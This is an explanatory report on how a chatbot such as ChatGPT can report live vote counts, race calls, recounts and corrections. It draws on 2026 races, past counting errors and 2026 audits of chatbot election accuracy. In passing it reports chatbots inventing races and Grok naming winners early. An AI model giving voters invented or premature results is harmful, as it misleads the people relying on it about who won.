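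The formula assumes that every remaining vote goes to A or B. If other candidates take 10 per cent of the remaining votes in the main example, B needs just over 51 per cent, which leaves A with just under 39. B still has to beat A by 12 points among those votes.

A chatbot can usefully include this figure when a user asks whether a candidate can still win. It should present the figure as its own calculation, not AP's, and compare it with B's share so far, as in "B needs about 56 per cent of the remaining votes and has won 46 per cent so far." This comparison doesn't mean that B is unlikely to win.

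### Eight days in Mississippi

The 2026 Senate race in Mississippi was hard to describe while votes were still being counted. Judin (2026) reported in *Democrat Scott Colom Leads Mississippi US Senate Race by 28 Votes* that at midnight on election night, Colom led Republican Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith by 28 votes out of nearly a million. Rounded to one decimal place, the candidates' percentages would have been identical or nearly so, so in a race this close a reply needs to give the number of votes as well. "Colom leads" would have been accurate but would have exaggerated the importance of 28 votes. Fowler (2026) put it better in National Public Radio's *Votes are still being counted in Mississippi U.S. Senate race*, writing that Colom was "only a handful of votes ahead".

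AP's Baker and Holt (2026) reported in *Why it’s still too early to call the US Senate race* that the gap had grown to nearly 2,500 votes by Friday 6 November, and that nobody knew how many ballots were left. Mississippi has no central system for reporting votes, and few of its 82 counties publish results online, so AP had to ask each county directly.

On Tuesday 10 November, a new batch of votes cut Colom's lead by 38, to 2,536 (Pittman, 2026, *Hyde-Smith Gains Just 38 Votes on Colom, Still 2,536 Behind*). By 9:45 p.m. Eastern time, Colom's lead had passed 2,800, according to *Scott Colom leads Mississippi Senate race by over 2,800 votes* (Inquisitr, 2026), a second-hand account of a *New York Times* report.

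AP called the race for Colom the next day, eight days after the election. Fowler and Moore (2026), in *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi Senate race*, reported the call at 6:04 p.m. Eastern. Greene (2026), in *Democrat Scott Colom Wins Nail-Biter Mississippi Senate Race*, reported that Colom had 49.1 per cent to Hyde-Smith's 48.8, with an estimated 98 per cent of ballots counted.

A chatbot that relied on those figures alone might have treated the call as premature. With about a million votes counted, the 0.3-point lead was roughly 3,000 votes, and the uncounted 2 per cent was about 20,000. By the formula, Hyde-Smith needed 57.5 per cent of those 20,000 to draw level, which a Republican could plausibly win in Mississippi.

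But there were probably far fewer than 20,000 votes left. By Monday, counties had processed about 14,200 provisional ballots and accepted about 80 per cent of them. About 2,700 postal ballots had not come back, and the deadline was Tuesday. The "98 per cent" depended on an estimate of turnout, while AP could ask counties how many ballots they had. Near the end of a close count, a chatbot should therefore not calculate the remaining votes from the expected vote if a better figure is available.

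Even a direct figure for the remaining ballots can be unclear. Inquisitr described 2,578 postal ballots as awaiting a count, while Baker described a similar number as not yet returned. Any ballots that voters never returned could not change the result.

The political scientist Jason Husser explained in WFDD's *How a political race can be called with just 2% of precincts* (2026) that AP can call a race with 2 per cent of precincts reporting. In Mississippi, however, AP waited for 98 per cent of the expected vote.

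### Poor, passable and good replies

Suppose a user asks "Who won the Senate race?" at 10:45 p.m. AP last updated the race at 10:40 p.m. and has not called it. Candidate A leads 54 to 46 per cent, with 600,000 of an expected 1,000,000 votes counted.

| Quality | Reply |
|---|---|
| Poor | A is on course to win the Senate race with 54 per cent of the vote. |
| Passable | A leads B by 54 to 46 per cent, with about 60 per cent of the vote counted. |
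| Good | AP has not declared a winner. A leads B by 324,000 votes to 276,000 (54 to 46 per cent), with about 60 per cent of the expected vote counted, according to AP at 10:40 p.m. Eastern. Most of the remaining ballots are postal votes, so the lead could change. |

The poor reply turns a partial count into a forecast. The figures don't support "on course", and a reader could mistake 54 per cent for the final result.

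The passable reply is accurate, and many news tickers use something similar. But it doesn't answer the question of who had won, and a user who reads it an hour later can't tell how old it is. It also gives no source to check.

The good reply answers the question first, then gives the count, the share counted, the source and the time. The sentence about postal ballots is the most useful part for understanding the lead, but it is also the riskiest, because the vote totals do not contain that information. ChatGPT should include it only if it has a current source, such as a statement from the state's election office. Otherwise it can just say that about 400,000 votes remain.

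ChatGPT also needs evidence before it says that AP has not declared a winner. If OpenAI receives AP's race calls and the entry for the race is empty, that is enough. If OpenAI receives only vote counts, its data can't show whether AP has called the race, and ChatGPT has to check AP's page for the race. If it can't, it should tell the user that it has no information about a race call.

Naming the organisation also matters. *CNN Projects Scott Colom to Defeat Cindy Hyde-Smith* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CNN projected a Colom win in the Mississippi race before AP called it. Until AP's call, it was accurate to say that AP had not declared a winner, but not that nobody had. CNN uses AP's vote count, so the two had probably reached different judgements from much the same numbers.

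When a count lasts for days, a single time stamp can mislead. If no county reports over a weekend, Friday's figures may still be current on Sunday. Giving the times of both the last change and the last check, as in "No change since Friday at 6 p.m., checked today at noon," prevents the user from mistaking a pause in the count for a broken service.

"A leads" describes the count so far, while "A is winning" suggests that the remaining votes will follow the same pattern. If B moves ahead on postal ballots, "B now leads after the county added 40,000 postal votes" is better than "B surged", which leaves out the reason for the change.

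### Ranked-choice counts, run-offs and recounts

In some races the candidate with the most votes has not necessarily won, even when officials have counted every ballot.

#### Ranked-choice counts

Alaska's voters rank the candidates in order of preference. If nobody wins more than half of the first choices, officials eliminate the candidate in last place and move each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice. They repeat this until one candidate has a majority of the ballots still being counted. Officials stop counting a ballot once all the candidates ranked on it have been eliminated.

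In a ranked-choice count, the leader can change without any new ballots arriving. In Maine's 2nd congressional district in 2018, Republican Bruce Poliquin led by about 2,000 first-choice votes, but Democrat Jared Golden won by about 3,500 after votes for eliminated candidates were transferred. The formula for two candidates does not work before the transfers, because the trailing candidate can gain votes from eliminated candidates as well as from uncounted ballots.

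Alaska scheduled any ranked-choice tabulation for its 2026 election for 18 November, fifteen days after the vote. Until then, a chatbot should label the figures as first choices and say whether anyone has a majority. On 10 November, with about 76 per cent of the vote counted, Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins led Republican Bernadette Wilson in the race for governor by 49.6 to 28.9 per cent. He did not have a majority, but calling the race wide open would also be misleading. Other candidates had 21.5 per cent, and Wilson would have needed about 98 per cent of their votes to overtake him on the ballots counted by then.

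Peltola's lead in the Senate race was much smaller at that point, and she was just over 1 percentage point short of a majority. AP called the race at 10:19 p.m. Eastern on 17 November, the evening before any ranked-choice tabulation. She had 144,302 votes, or 50.1 per cent, a few hundred more than half. The last ballots could have pushed her back below 50 per cent and triggered the tabulation.

The call was still reasonable. Sullivan had 131,844 votes, and all the other candidates together had about 12,000. If Peltola had slipped just below half, Sullivan would have needed nearly all of those 12,000 votes to catch her. A chatbot could report that AP had declared Peltola the winner but the state had not finished its count. It also had to keep Senator Sullivan's votes separate from the 4,760 received by Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., another candidate in the race.

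#### American run-offs

In most American races, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Colom won in Mississippi with about 49 per cent. In Georgia in November 2020, Republican Senator David Perdue won 49.7 per cent and finished ahead of Democrat Jon Ossoff. But Georgia required a majority, as Brazil does for its president, so the race went to a run-off two months later, which Perdue lost.

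If a race may go to a run-off, the chatbot has to report who is ahead and whether that candidate has a majority. "Perdue leads with 49.7 per cent and needs more than 50 per cent to avoid a run-off" does this in one sentence. Once AP has named the two run-off candidates, the chatbot should write that they "advance to a run-off" and give its date. It should not write that the first-placed candidate won the first round, since many users would remember only the word "won".

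#### Recounts

A chatbot should not assume that a close result will lead to a recount. Baker gives the recount rules for several states with close races in 2026.

| State | When a recount can take place |
|---|---|
| Mississippi | Only if a court orders one |
| Tennessee | Only as part of a legal challenge |
| Alaska | Automatically after a tie, or if a candidate asks within five days of certification |
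| Minnesota | If a candidate asks; public funding is available when the margin is below 0.25% |
| North Carolina | If a candidate asks and the margin is 1% or less |

In both Minnesota's 1st congressional district and Tennessee's 4th, about 300 votes separated the candidates on 10 November. The statement "The loser can request a recount" would have been correct only for the Minnesota race. In Mississippi, no automatic or requested recount could follow, which may help explain why AP called the Senate race there at a margin of 0.3 points, although it often holds off when the margin is below half a point.

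In Kansas, the close race for governor triggered an audit, in which officials counted selected ballots by hand to check the results. A chatbot that called this a recount would have led users to think that officials were counting every vote again.

During a recount, ChatGPT should keep reporting the original count and add that a recount is under way. In South Carolina's 2nd district, Republican Joe Wilson led Democrat Zyon Khalia by about 3,000 votes in the original count when a recount began. If ChatGPT replaced that count with the first recount figures, thousands of votes would seem to disappear. It should replace the original count only when AP or election officials publish a complete new one.

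### When a candidate claims victory

Candidates often claim to have won before anyone can know. Early on 4 November 2020, Trump said "Frankly, we did win this election" while Pennsylvania still had many postal ballots to count. Before the 2026 midterms, experts expected some politicians to claim on election night that the vote was rigged, according to CBS News' *Why some 2026 races won't be decided on election night* (2026).

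In Mississippi, Hyde-Smith's X account posted on 5 November that she was "going to represent Mississippi in the United States Senate" for the next six years. The account also posted that thousands of uncounted votes from Republican counties would help her. This was plausible, but it depended on who had cast the remaining ballots, and people whose ballots arrive late or need checking may not vote like the rest of their county. Colom stayed ahead as counties added those votes.

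A chatbot couldn't have known that on 5 November. It could have reported that Colom was narrowly ahead, that AP had not declared a winner, and that Hyde-Smith expected votes from Republican counties to decide the race in her favour. The user would then see the count before the claim and know who made the claim. "Both sides say they can win" would leave out the fact that one candidate had more votes.

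The same caution applies to a candidate's statement that turns out to be right. Colom called on Hyde-Smith to concede shortly before CNN's projection. He went on to win, but his statement was no better evidence of the result than hers.

After a race call, the chatbot should name the winner even if the loser refuses to concede, because a concession has no legal force. If the loser is contesting the result, the reply can add the loser's stated reason and the status of any court case. Greene cited the law professor Derek Muller on the options a losing candidate in Mississippi still had, including a legal challenge. A possible challenge makes the call uncertain only if it could realistically change enough votes to alter the outcome.

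### How wording and delay affect trust

Experiments offer some guidance on how to describe a slow count, though the closest ones did not involve chatbots. In *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, Mackenzie Lockhart and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted an election less when the results took longer, and that explaining the delay in advance countered this effect.

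The finding about timing is the most useful one for a chatbot. If a state counts postal ballots last, ChatGPT should explain this while the early leader is still ahead. Once the lead has changed, the same explanation can look like an excuse, especially to supporters of the candidate who has fallen behind. But the experiment measured survey answers, so it doesn't show whether one sentence in a chatbot's reply would have the same effect on someone watching their own candidate lose a lead.

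A second experiment concerned forecasts. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) that people were more certain who would win when they saw a candidate's probability of winning than when they saw a projected vote share. An 80 per cent probability can look like a landslide even if the expected margin is only a few points.

A reply about a partial count carries a similar risk, because it may contain A's share of the vote, the share of votes counted and the share B needs. A user could easily mistake "60 per cent counted" for a candidate's support or chance of winning. It is probably safer to leave out the share B needs unless the user asks for it, and to write "about 400,000 votes remain" beside the percentage counted.

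OpenAI could test this before the 2028 election by showing each person the poor, passable or good reply at random, followed by an update in which B takes the lead. It could then ask whether anyone had declared a winner by the time of the first reply, to check whether people had understood the count, and whether the change of lead seemed suspicious, to check whether the wording had prepared them for it.

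## How wrong results arise and how they are corrected

A carefully worded reply can still contain a wrong number. The error may have started at an election office, at AP, in the results feed, in the model's reading of the feed or on a web page. A stale answer, by contrast, was right when ChatGPT wrote it, but newer figures have since replaced it. During a count almost every correct answer goes stale, often within minutes, and a user who rereads one later may not be able to tell whether it was ever right.

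### Errors at the election office

Early on 4 November 2020, the clerk of Shiawassee County, Michigan, typed an extra zero and gave Joe Biden 153,710 votes instead of 15,371. The county had only 55,612 registered voters, according to FactCheck.org's *Clerical Error Prompts Unfounded Claims About Michigan Results* (2020). The state included the figure in a file it sent to Decision Desk HQ, which supplies election results to news sites. The company published the figure because it "does not correct/amend/adjust any state provided file", according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in Check Your Fact's *Viral Image Claims Michigan ‘Magically Found’ Over 130,000 Votes* (2020).

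The clerk told AFP that she corrected the total "probably within 20 minutes", according to BOOM. Between 5:04 and 5:43 a.m., Biden's statewide total on Decision Desk HQ's map fell by 110,796. The typo had added 138,339 votes, so other counties probably reported about 27,500 new Biden votes in that time.

AP's check against voter registration should stop an error that large, but it would not have stopped the one in Antrim County, Michigan, on the same night. Soon after 4 a.m., the county published results that put Biden ahead of Donald Trump by 7,769 votes to 4,509. Their combined votes were well below the county's 22,082 registered voters. Trump had actually won by 9,748 to 5,960.

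Halderman (2021) traced the mistake for the state government in *Analysis of the Antrim County, Michigan November 2020 Election Incident*. In October the county had corrected three ballot designs but not updated the memory cards in most of its scanners. One correction added a blank line to a ballot, which raised the identification number of every later choice by one. For example, a scanner with the old design recorded a vote for Trump as number 970, which the county's software read as Biden.

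The county learned of the problem at about 8:15 a.m. and took the results down. Its second version, on 5 November, was also wrong, because staff had typed in the correct totals without deleting all the old ones. That version contained 17,327 votes for president, although only 16,044 people had voted. The presidential figures were right from 6 November, but the county corrected other races twice more that month.

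A results service can make the same mistake as Antrim County. If OpenAI matches candidates to AP's data by number, and one list changes before the other, ChatGPT will show votes under the wrong candidate's name. Checking that the names also match would prevent this.

Official sources sometimes conflict because one of them is wrong. In 2022, Idaho's state website left out more than 700 votes, which made a Democrat appear to have won a state House seat. Jerome County officials noticed that the website did not match their own count, and the corrected total showed that the Republican had won (Ridler, 2022, *Idaho House seat goes to Republican after glitch reported*). AP, which compares several sources, had not called the race.

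Even a certified result can be wrong. On 23 November 2026, officials certified that Republican Edward Schimmel had won Ohio's 44th House District by 40 votes. Eight days later, Lucas County disclosed that it had left out 2,567 early ballots, and the corrected count put Democrat David Fournier ahead by 312 votes (Carbonaro, 2026, *Ohio election flips to Democrat after officials find uncounted ballots*). Staff had rebuilt the election database after a problem with one ballot design and never added back two days of results they had saved separately.

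The county board certified the new result on 4 December, after a recount, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. election board in Ohio county with missing votes certifies updated results* (2026). For the eight days before the county's disclosure, a chatbot that used the earlier certified result would have named the wrong winner, even though that result was the best source available. A service that stops checking a race after certification could keep naming the wrong winner indefinitely. It is unclear whether AP had called this race.

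Other mistakes only delay the count. In Wisconsin's primary for governor in August 2026, Milwaukee staff copied audit logs onto flash drives instead of results. This delayed the results from about 28,000 absentee ballots by at least an hour in a close race, according to Action News Jax's *Election 2026* (2026). ChatGPT's figures would have been correct during that hour, but a user would have needed to know that a large batch of votes was missing.

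### AP's mistakes and withdrawn race calls

There appears to be no well-documented public case of AP sending customers a mistyped vote count. That doesn't show such errors are rare, because AP says it corrects most mistakes within minutes, and few people would notice them. Cases of AP declaring the wrong winner are easier to find.

In June 2024 AP reported that Carol Murphy had won a Democratic primary for the House in New Jersey, but the winner was Herb Conaway. AP withdrew the article and named the correct winner in a notice, the Associated Press' *STORY REMOVED* (2024). The notice covers only the article, so the results feed may have been right throughout.

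AP has also withdrawn race calls. At 10:59 p.m. Pacific time on election night in 2018, it called California's 21st congressional district for Republican David Valadao, who led by about 4,400 votes (Los Angeles Times, 2018). His lead shrank as officials counted postal ballots. Decision Desk HQ withdrew its own call for Valadao on 21 November (Finnigan, 2018, *RACE CALL RETRACTION IN CA-21*). AP withdrew its call five days later, almost three weeks after making it, when new totals put Democrat TJ Cox ahead by 438 votes (Associated Press, 2018).

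In 2024 AP called Montana's House District 57 for Republican Marty Malone, then withdrew the call when Democrat Scott Rosenzweig moved 20 votes ahead. AP had relied on an incorrect estimate of how many votes remained to be counted, according to FOX 41 Yakima's *AP withdraws winner declaration in Montana House District 57 race*. After a recount, Rosenzweig won by 3,802 votes to 3,785, according to the Montana Secretary of State's *2024 General Election State Canvass*.

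At one point Malone led Rosenzweig by 3,654 votes to 3,599, and officials later added 333 votes. Rosenzweig needed just over 58 per cent of those to overtake Malone and won about 61 per cent. If AP called the race around the time of the earlier count and wrongly estimated that fewer than 55 votes were left, Malone's lead would have looked mathematically safe.

AP sometimes withdraws a call even though the candidate it declared the winner is still ahead. In November 2018 it called North Carolina's 9th congressional district for Republican Mark Harris after his opponent conceded. It withdrew the call three weeks later, while Harris still led by 905 votes, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The state election board had delayed certification because of alleged fraud involving postal ballots.

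The press does not seem to have reported the AP withdrawing any race call in 2026, though a withdrawal in a small race could have gone unreported. Decision Desk HQ withdrew a call that year in the Democratic primary for New Jersey's 11th congressional district. Late votes in one county had swung by 65 points compared with the absentee vote, according to Mediaite's *Decision Desk HQ RETRACTS New Jersey Democratic Primary Call as Race Tightens*.

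If OpenAI receives AP's race calls, it has to keep checking them after AP declares a winner. Software that treats a call as permanent would have kept listing Valadao and Malone as winners. A dated statement that "AP has declared Valadao the winner" would have remained a true account of what AP did on election night, even though "Valadao won" turned out to be false.

### Test results and other faults in the feed

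On 27 October 2024, nine days before the election, the Pennsylvania television station WNEP showed Kamala Harris winning the state during a Formula 1 race broadcast. The graphic gave her 3,293,712 votes to Trump's 2,997,793, with 100 per cent counted, according to The Washington Times (2024). The station said it had shown randomly generated test results by mistake. *An ABC News affiliate in Pennsylvania accidentally aired test election results* (O'Rourke, 2024) reported that social media users presented the image as proof of cheating.

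The Pennsylvania case was at least the third of its kind in four years. A Detroit station showed Trump winning Michigan during an episode of *The Bachelorette* in October 2020, and a Phoenix station showed Katie Hobbs winning the Arizona governor's race in October 2022. AP generated the Phoenix figures, according to PolitiFact. An AP spokesperson told Gigafact (2022) that AP gives customers "clearly labeled test data", but the label evidently did not prevent the mistake. It is unclear who supplied the Pennsylvania figures.

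A check for implausible figures might have missed the Phoenix graphic, because random numbers can look realistic. The graphic gave Hobbs 53 per cent, and she went on to win with 50.33 per cent. Tests also continue until shortly before the vote. For its 2026 primary, the California Secretary of State scheduled a final test for media customers on the Saturday before Election Day. A developer can read the test marker in AP's data and can also block all vote counts until Election Day. Such a block would have stopped all three broadcasts.

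Real results can also end up in a test system. In June 2026, reporters in Nevada briefly saw partial counts from nine counties because officials had left an internal results site connected to a testing environment, according to Hoodline's *Nevada's Election Test Site Briefly Spills Early Results To Press* (2026). Hoodline uses AI to help write its articles, so its report is weaker evidence than the television cases.

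There is no known case of ChatGPT showing test results, or of a fault in AP's feed to OpenAI. Anyone outside AP and OpenAI who saw such an error would have trouble proving where it came from.

### Mistakes by the model and old web pages

No public report seems to document a chatbot swapping two candidates' vote totals after receiving the correct ones from a feed. Few chatbots had such a feed before the autumn of 2026, and a tester would need AP's figures from the same moment to prove the mistake. The risk is therefore still inferred from how language models work.

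Chatbots inventing races is better documented than chatbots treating expected results as real ones. For example, Schaul and Duncan found an invented Missouri Senate race in one of ChatGPT's voter guides. The closest known case of the second error may be from 2024, when Grok named winners early.

The AI evaluation company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This is a reason to be cautious about anything ChatGPT adds to AP's count. The study covered election questions in general, so the figure is not an error rate for vote counts.

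A chatbot that searches the web can also find results that were once correct, or that officials have since corrected. In March 2026, sixteen months after the election in Montana, Branch Politics' *Montana State Representative, District 57* still named Malone as the winner. An article in The Manchester Mirror (2020), dated 16 November, gave Trump's lead in Antrim County as 2,494 votes. That number came from the county's faulty second version of the results, but the county had certified a lead of 3,788 ten days earlier. Neither page looks unreliable, so a model has to compare it with a later official source.

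### Ten minutes of a wrong total

Suppose a county reports 30,000 votes for candidate B instead of 3,000, and the mistake gets past AP's checks. The county and AP correct it ten minutes later. OpenAI fetches AP's figures once a minute, and no other votes arrive in the meantime.

| Time | AP's figures | What happens in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 p.m. | B leads by 520,000 to 505,000 (wrong) | It still has the previous figures |
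| 9:01 | No change | It fetches the wrong total |
| 9:04 | No change | A user asks who is ahead, and ChatGPT replies that B leads by 15,000 votes |
| 9:10 | A leads by 505,000 to 493,000 (correct) | It still has the wrong total |
| 9:11 | No change | It fetches the correct total, so new replies are right |
| 9:30 | No change | The user reopens the conversation and reads that B leads |

ChatGPT gives wrong answers for ten minutes, the same length of time that AP's figures are wrong. If 500 people a minute ask about the race, 5,000 of them are told that the wrong candidate is ahead. Fetching the figures less often would not help on average. If OpenAI fetched them every 15 minutes, it would not pick up the error in a third of cases, but in the rest ChatGPT would show the wrong total for 15 minutes, so the average would still be ten.

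After 9:11, a broadcaster can correct its graphic for everyone still watching, and a website shows the new total to anyone who reloads the page. But the 5,000 separate replies ChatGPT has already sent stay in users' conversations and in any links or screenshots they have shared.

The wrong reply can also affect later ones, because a model normally reads the earlier conversation before replying. If the user asks at 9:15 whether B's lead is safe, ChatGPT may rely on the 15,000-vote lead it reported earlier. If it looks up the race again and finds A ahead, it should explain the contradiction: "A leads by 12,000 votes. I told you earlier that B was ahead, but AP has since reduced B's total by 27,000." It should attribute the change to a typing error only if AP or the county has confirmed one.

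Screenshots of an error can keep circulating after it is corrected, whatever medium it appeared in. The man who first posted the Michigan maps in 2020 deleted his tweet when he learned of the typo, but other people shared the maps tens of thousands of times. Some of the screenshots appeared in reverse order, according to 10TV, which made the removal of votes that Biden never had look like a sudden gain.

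Fact-checkers could explain those maps because Decision Desk HQ's updates were public. If someone posts a screenshot of ChatGPT naming the wrong leader, outsiders cannot check whether it is genuine, because ChatGPT conversations are private. OpenAI would have to look in its own records.

### Ways to correct an answer

| Remedy | Effect for the user who asked at 9:04 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamp | Shows how old the figures are, but not that they were wrong | A few extra words |
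| Display that updates itself | Shows the correct total when the user returns | More engineering, and the text around it may contradict it |
| Fresh lookup at each question | Gives the correct total if the user asks again | More requests and slightly slower replies |
| Suspension of the feed | None, because ChatGPT has already replied | Other users lose correct results |
| Public correction notice | Explains the mistake if the user sees it | Staff time, and more attention to the mistake |

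OpenAI promised live vote counts "as results roll in", which implies that ChatGPT gets new figures during the night. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT looks up the figures again for every question, and it is not known to apply any of the other four remedies to AP's counts.

A time stamp is so easy to add that there is little reason to leave it out. It helps readers recognize stale answers, since most people understand that a count from 9 p.m. will be out of date by midnight. It helps less with a wrong race call, because few people expect a declared winner to change.

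A self-updating display is the only one of the five that can correct the original reply. However, if the model has written "B leads by 15,000 votes" beneath it, that sentence will stay the same when the display changes. The model should therefore leave the leader and the margin to the display. The display should also mark corrections with a note such as "B's total corrected at 9:10 p.m.", so that users who remember the old number do not think votes have disappeared.

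Suspending the feed limits how many people see a mistake, but the suspension can last much longer than the mistake would have. After Antrim County took down its results, it showed zero votes for more than 24 hours, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan's Antrim County reports zero votes due to 'skewed results'* (2020). A chatbot that treated the zeros as a real count would have reported that nobody had voted there. If OpenAI suspends the results for a race, ChatGPT should tell users that the figures are under review and link to the election office.

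It would also be better to suspend one race than the whole feed. A customer can overrule AP's data for a single race, as *The New York Times* did in 2020. It stopped accepting AP's call for Democrat Tom Malinowski in a New Jersey House race as his lead shrank, according to The Michigan Star's *New York Times Retracts Report That New Jersey Democrat Won House Race*. Malinowski went on to win, so the newspaper's caution deprived its readers of a correct call.

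AP's notices about its articles are a reasonable model for a public correction. *US--Election 2024-SD-U.S. House-1, CORRECTIVE* (Associated Press, 2024) identified the story, its date and the mistake, which was about a congressman's earlier career. A notice about a vote count would need the race, the wrong and correct figures, and the times when ChatGPT started and stopped showing the wrong one. OpenAI could not sensibly publish a notice for every small correction, but it could publish one whenever ChatGPT had named the wrong leader or winner.

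OpenAI could also add a correction to each affected conversation, which would reach people who never see a public notice. To do this, it would have to record which version of AP's figures each reply used. Some users might find an unrequested message unsettling, so it would be best to reserve these corrections for the most serious mistakes.

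## How to measure whether the answers are accurate

OpenAI can correct only the mistakes it knows about. To find out how often ChatGPT gets a result wrong, someone has to question it throughout a count and compare each reply with the figures AP was publishing at that moment. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Four organisations audited chatbots on other election questions in 2026, and their results for ChatGPT ranged from no errors to problems in about one answer in ten.

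### What the 2026 audits asked

Forum AI's study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok found a factual error in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections, Bloomberg Government reported on 20 May. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a fuller version of the same report, gives Grok's rate as nearly 52 per cent. If the four chatbots answered equal numbers of election questions, the other three averaged about 30 per cent.

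Forum also found that 90 per cent of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure is hard to use as a measure of accuracy, because an answer with every fact right could still fail for citing a poor source. Forum graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with help from experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics, so it is unclear how well the model judged answers about American elections.

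Anthropic told Bloomberg that it would welcome reviewing the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The other three companies did not comment. Anthropic's request was reasonable, because a reviewer needs the questions, answers and grades to tell a chatbot's mistakes from the grader's.

States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google AI in two rounds, in late 2025 and early 2026. It used questions that voters often ask about registration, polling places, election dates, postal voting, candidates and how officials count results. Between the rounds, the rate of verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2 per cent to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9 per cent to zero for Google AI.

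Despite the zero, many answers were incomplete. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* (2026) covered nearly 1,000 responses about six closely contested states. ChatGPT left out candidates in nearly 90 per cent of its answers about races for governor.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies disinformation, gives the most detailed account of an audit's method. ISD tested six models in June. For each of ten states, it wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading ones based on false or disputed claims. It asked each model every question in English and Spanish, which produced 400 answers per model and 2,400 in total.

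The researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each ordinary question before grading. An AI model then flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts made the decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89.3 per cent of its answers to the 150 ordinary English questions accurate and complete. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 84 per cent, and the other four models scored between 61 and 66 per cent. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini was eight answers, which could easily be chance because ISD asked each question only once.

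In October, the research group Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) published interim results from a much larger collection. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and were about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races.

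In IFPG's October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, the remaining four (Google's products and Perplexity) averaged about 7 per cent, so ChatGPT may have done worse than most of them. IFPG's announcement does not give the size of the October sample, and the 151,872 answers cannot be used to estimate how precise these percentages are.

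#### None of them tested a live count

The published results of these four audits don't cover a vote count in progress, and neither does the *Washington Post*'s test of voter guides. ISD's closest questions were about procedures that don't change during election night, such as whether Arizona would count ballots by hand and whether Ohio counts provisional ballots only in close races.

IFPG did ask who was projected to win, but answering that before the election requires a forecast. It also planned a final set of questions about winners, legal disputes and final results, and expected to publish its last report in early November, but that report does not appear to be public. It would be the closest thing to a test of answers about results, though questions about final results are easier to answer than questions about a race that is still changing.

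Two monitoring projects came closer to measuring how quickly chatbots' answers reflect new events. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* took measurements every day and had collected 274,931 responses by the eve of the midterms. It covered Alaska's Senate race, in which two candidates were named Sullivan, a good test of whether a chatbot can tell them apart. Daily measurements can show that a model's answers changed after an update, but they are too infrequent to track how answers change on election night.

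Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) described hundreds of chatbot responses about California's race for governor. Chatbots that searched the web picked up breaking news within hours. Some that relied on their training discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential campaign without mentioning that the same person was now running for governor. A delay of a few hours is tolerable during a campaign, but on election night it could miss most of the count. In Brazil's run-off, the court counted almost every vote within three hours.

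### Why the error rates differ

| Audit | When tested | What counted against the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center | Early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% for ChatGPT |
| Forum AI, in The Star | By May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% for four chatbots together |
| ISD, in de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | An answer that was wrong, outdated, incomplete or unclear | 10.7% for GPT-5.5 in English, 18% in Spanish |
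| IFPG, in Gardner | October 2026 | A wrong or outdated fact about voting | About 10% for ChatGPT |

The auditors used different definitions of failure, so the table is not evidence that ChatGPT got worse during the year. Across ISD's six models, 6 per cent of the ordinary English answers were plainly inaccurate. The figure rises to 12 per cent with outdated answers included, and to 29 per cent with incomplete or unclear ones as well. ISD's and IFPG's figures for ChatGPT are similar partly by coincidence, because only ISD's includes answers that were correct but left something out.

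The length of the answers also affects how many are marked wrong. Suppose each fact in an answer has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with three facts then has about a 6 per cent chance of containing an error, and one with 20 facts has about a 33 per cent chance. Forum AI failed any answer with at least one error, so long answers about the news could produce a high failure rate even if most of their facts were right. A reply about a vote count usually contains only a few facts, which should help ChatGPT, but each of them can change within minutes.

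ISD also chose some states because they had recently changed their election rules, and these states were harder for the models. In Arizona, every model except Gemini gave an outdated deadline for voters to fix signature problems on postal ballots. States United asked more basic questions, which may be one reason it found no errors.

Testing a model may not show how the product built on it behaves. ISD questioned GPT-5.5 and four other models through the APIs that developers use, with web search switched on, and acknowledged that the companies' own apps may have additional safeguards. It also noted that its June tests may not reflect the work OpenAI and Anthropic did with Democracy Works. Using the API would invalidate a test of vote counts, because OpenAI has promised AP's counts only in ChatGPT and the tester might never reach them.

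ISD tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the midterms, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, Google had released Gemini 4 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, so ISD's results describe an older generation of models. The States United tests were older still. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but we can't assume this for vote counts, because accuracy there depends heavily on the feed and the software around the model.

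### ChatGPT's record on the election nights

There appears to be no independent test, detailed user report or company statement on how ChatGPT's vote counts worked on 4 October, 25 October or 3 November 2026.

Public information does not establish whether the feed was running for Brazil's first round on 4 October. OpenAI had promised live counts from the autumn but gave no launch date, even in its October update. It may have shown the first-round count without reporting on it, or launched the service between the two rounds.

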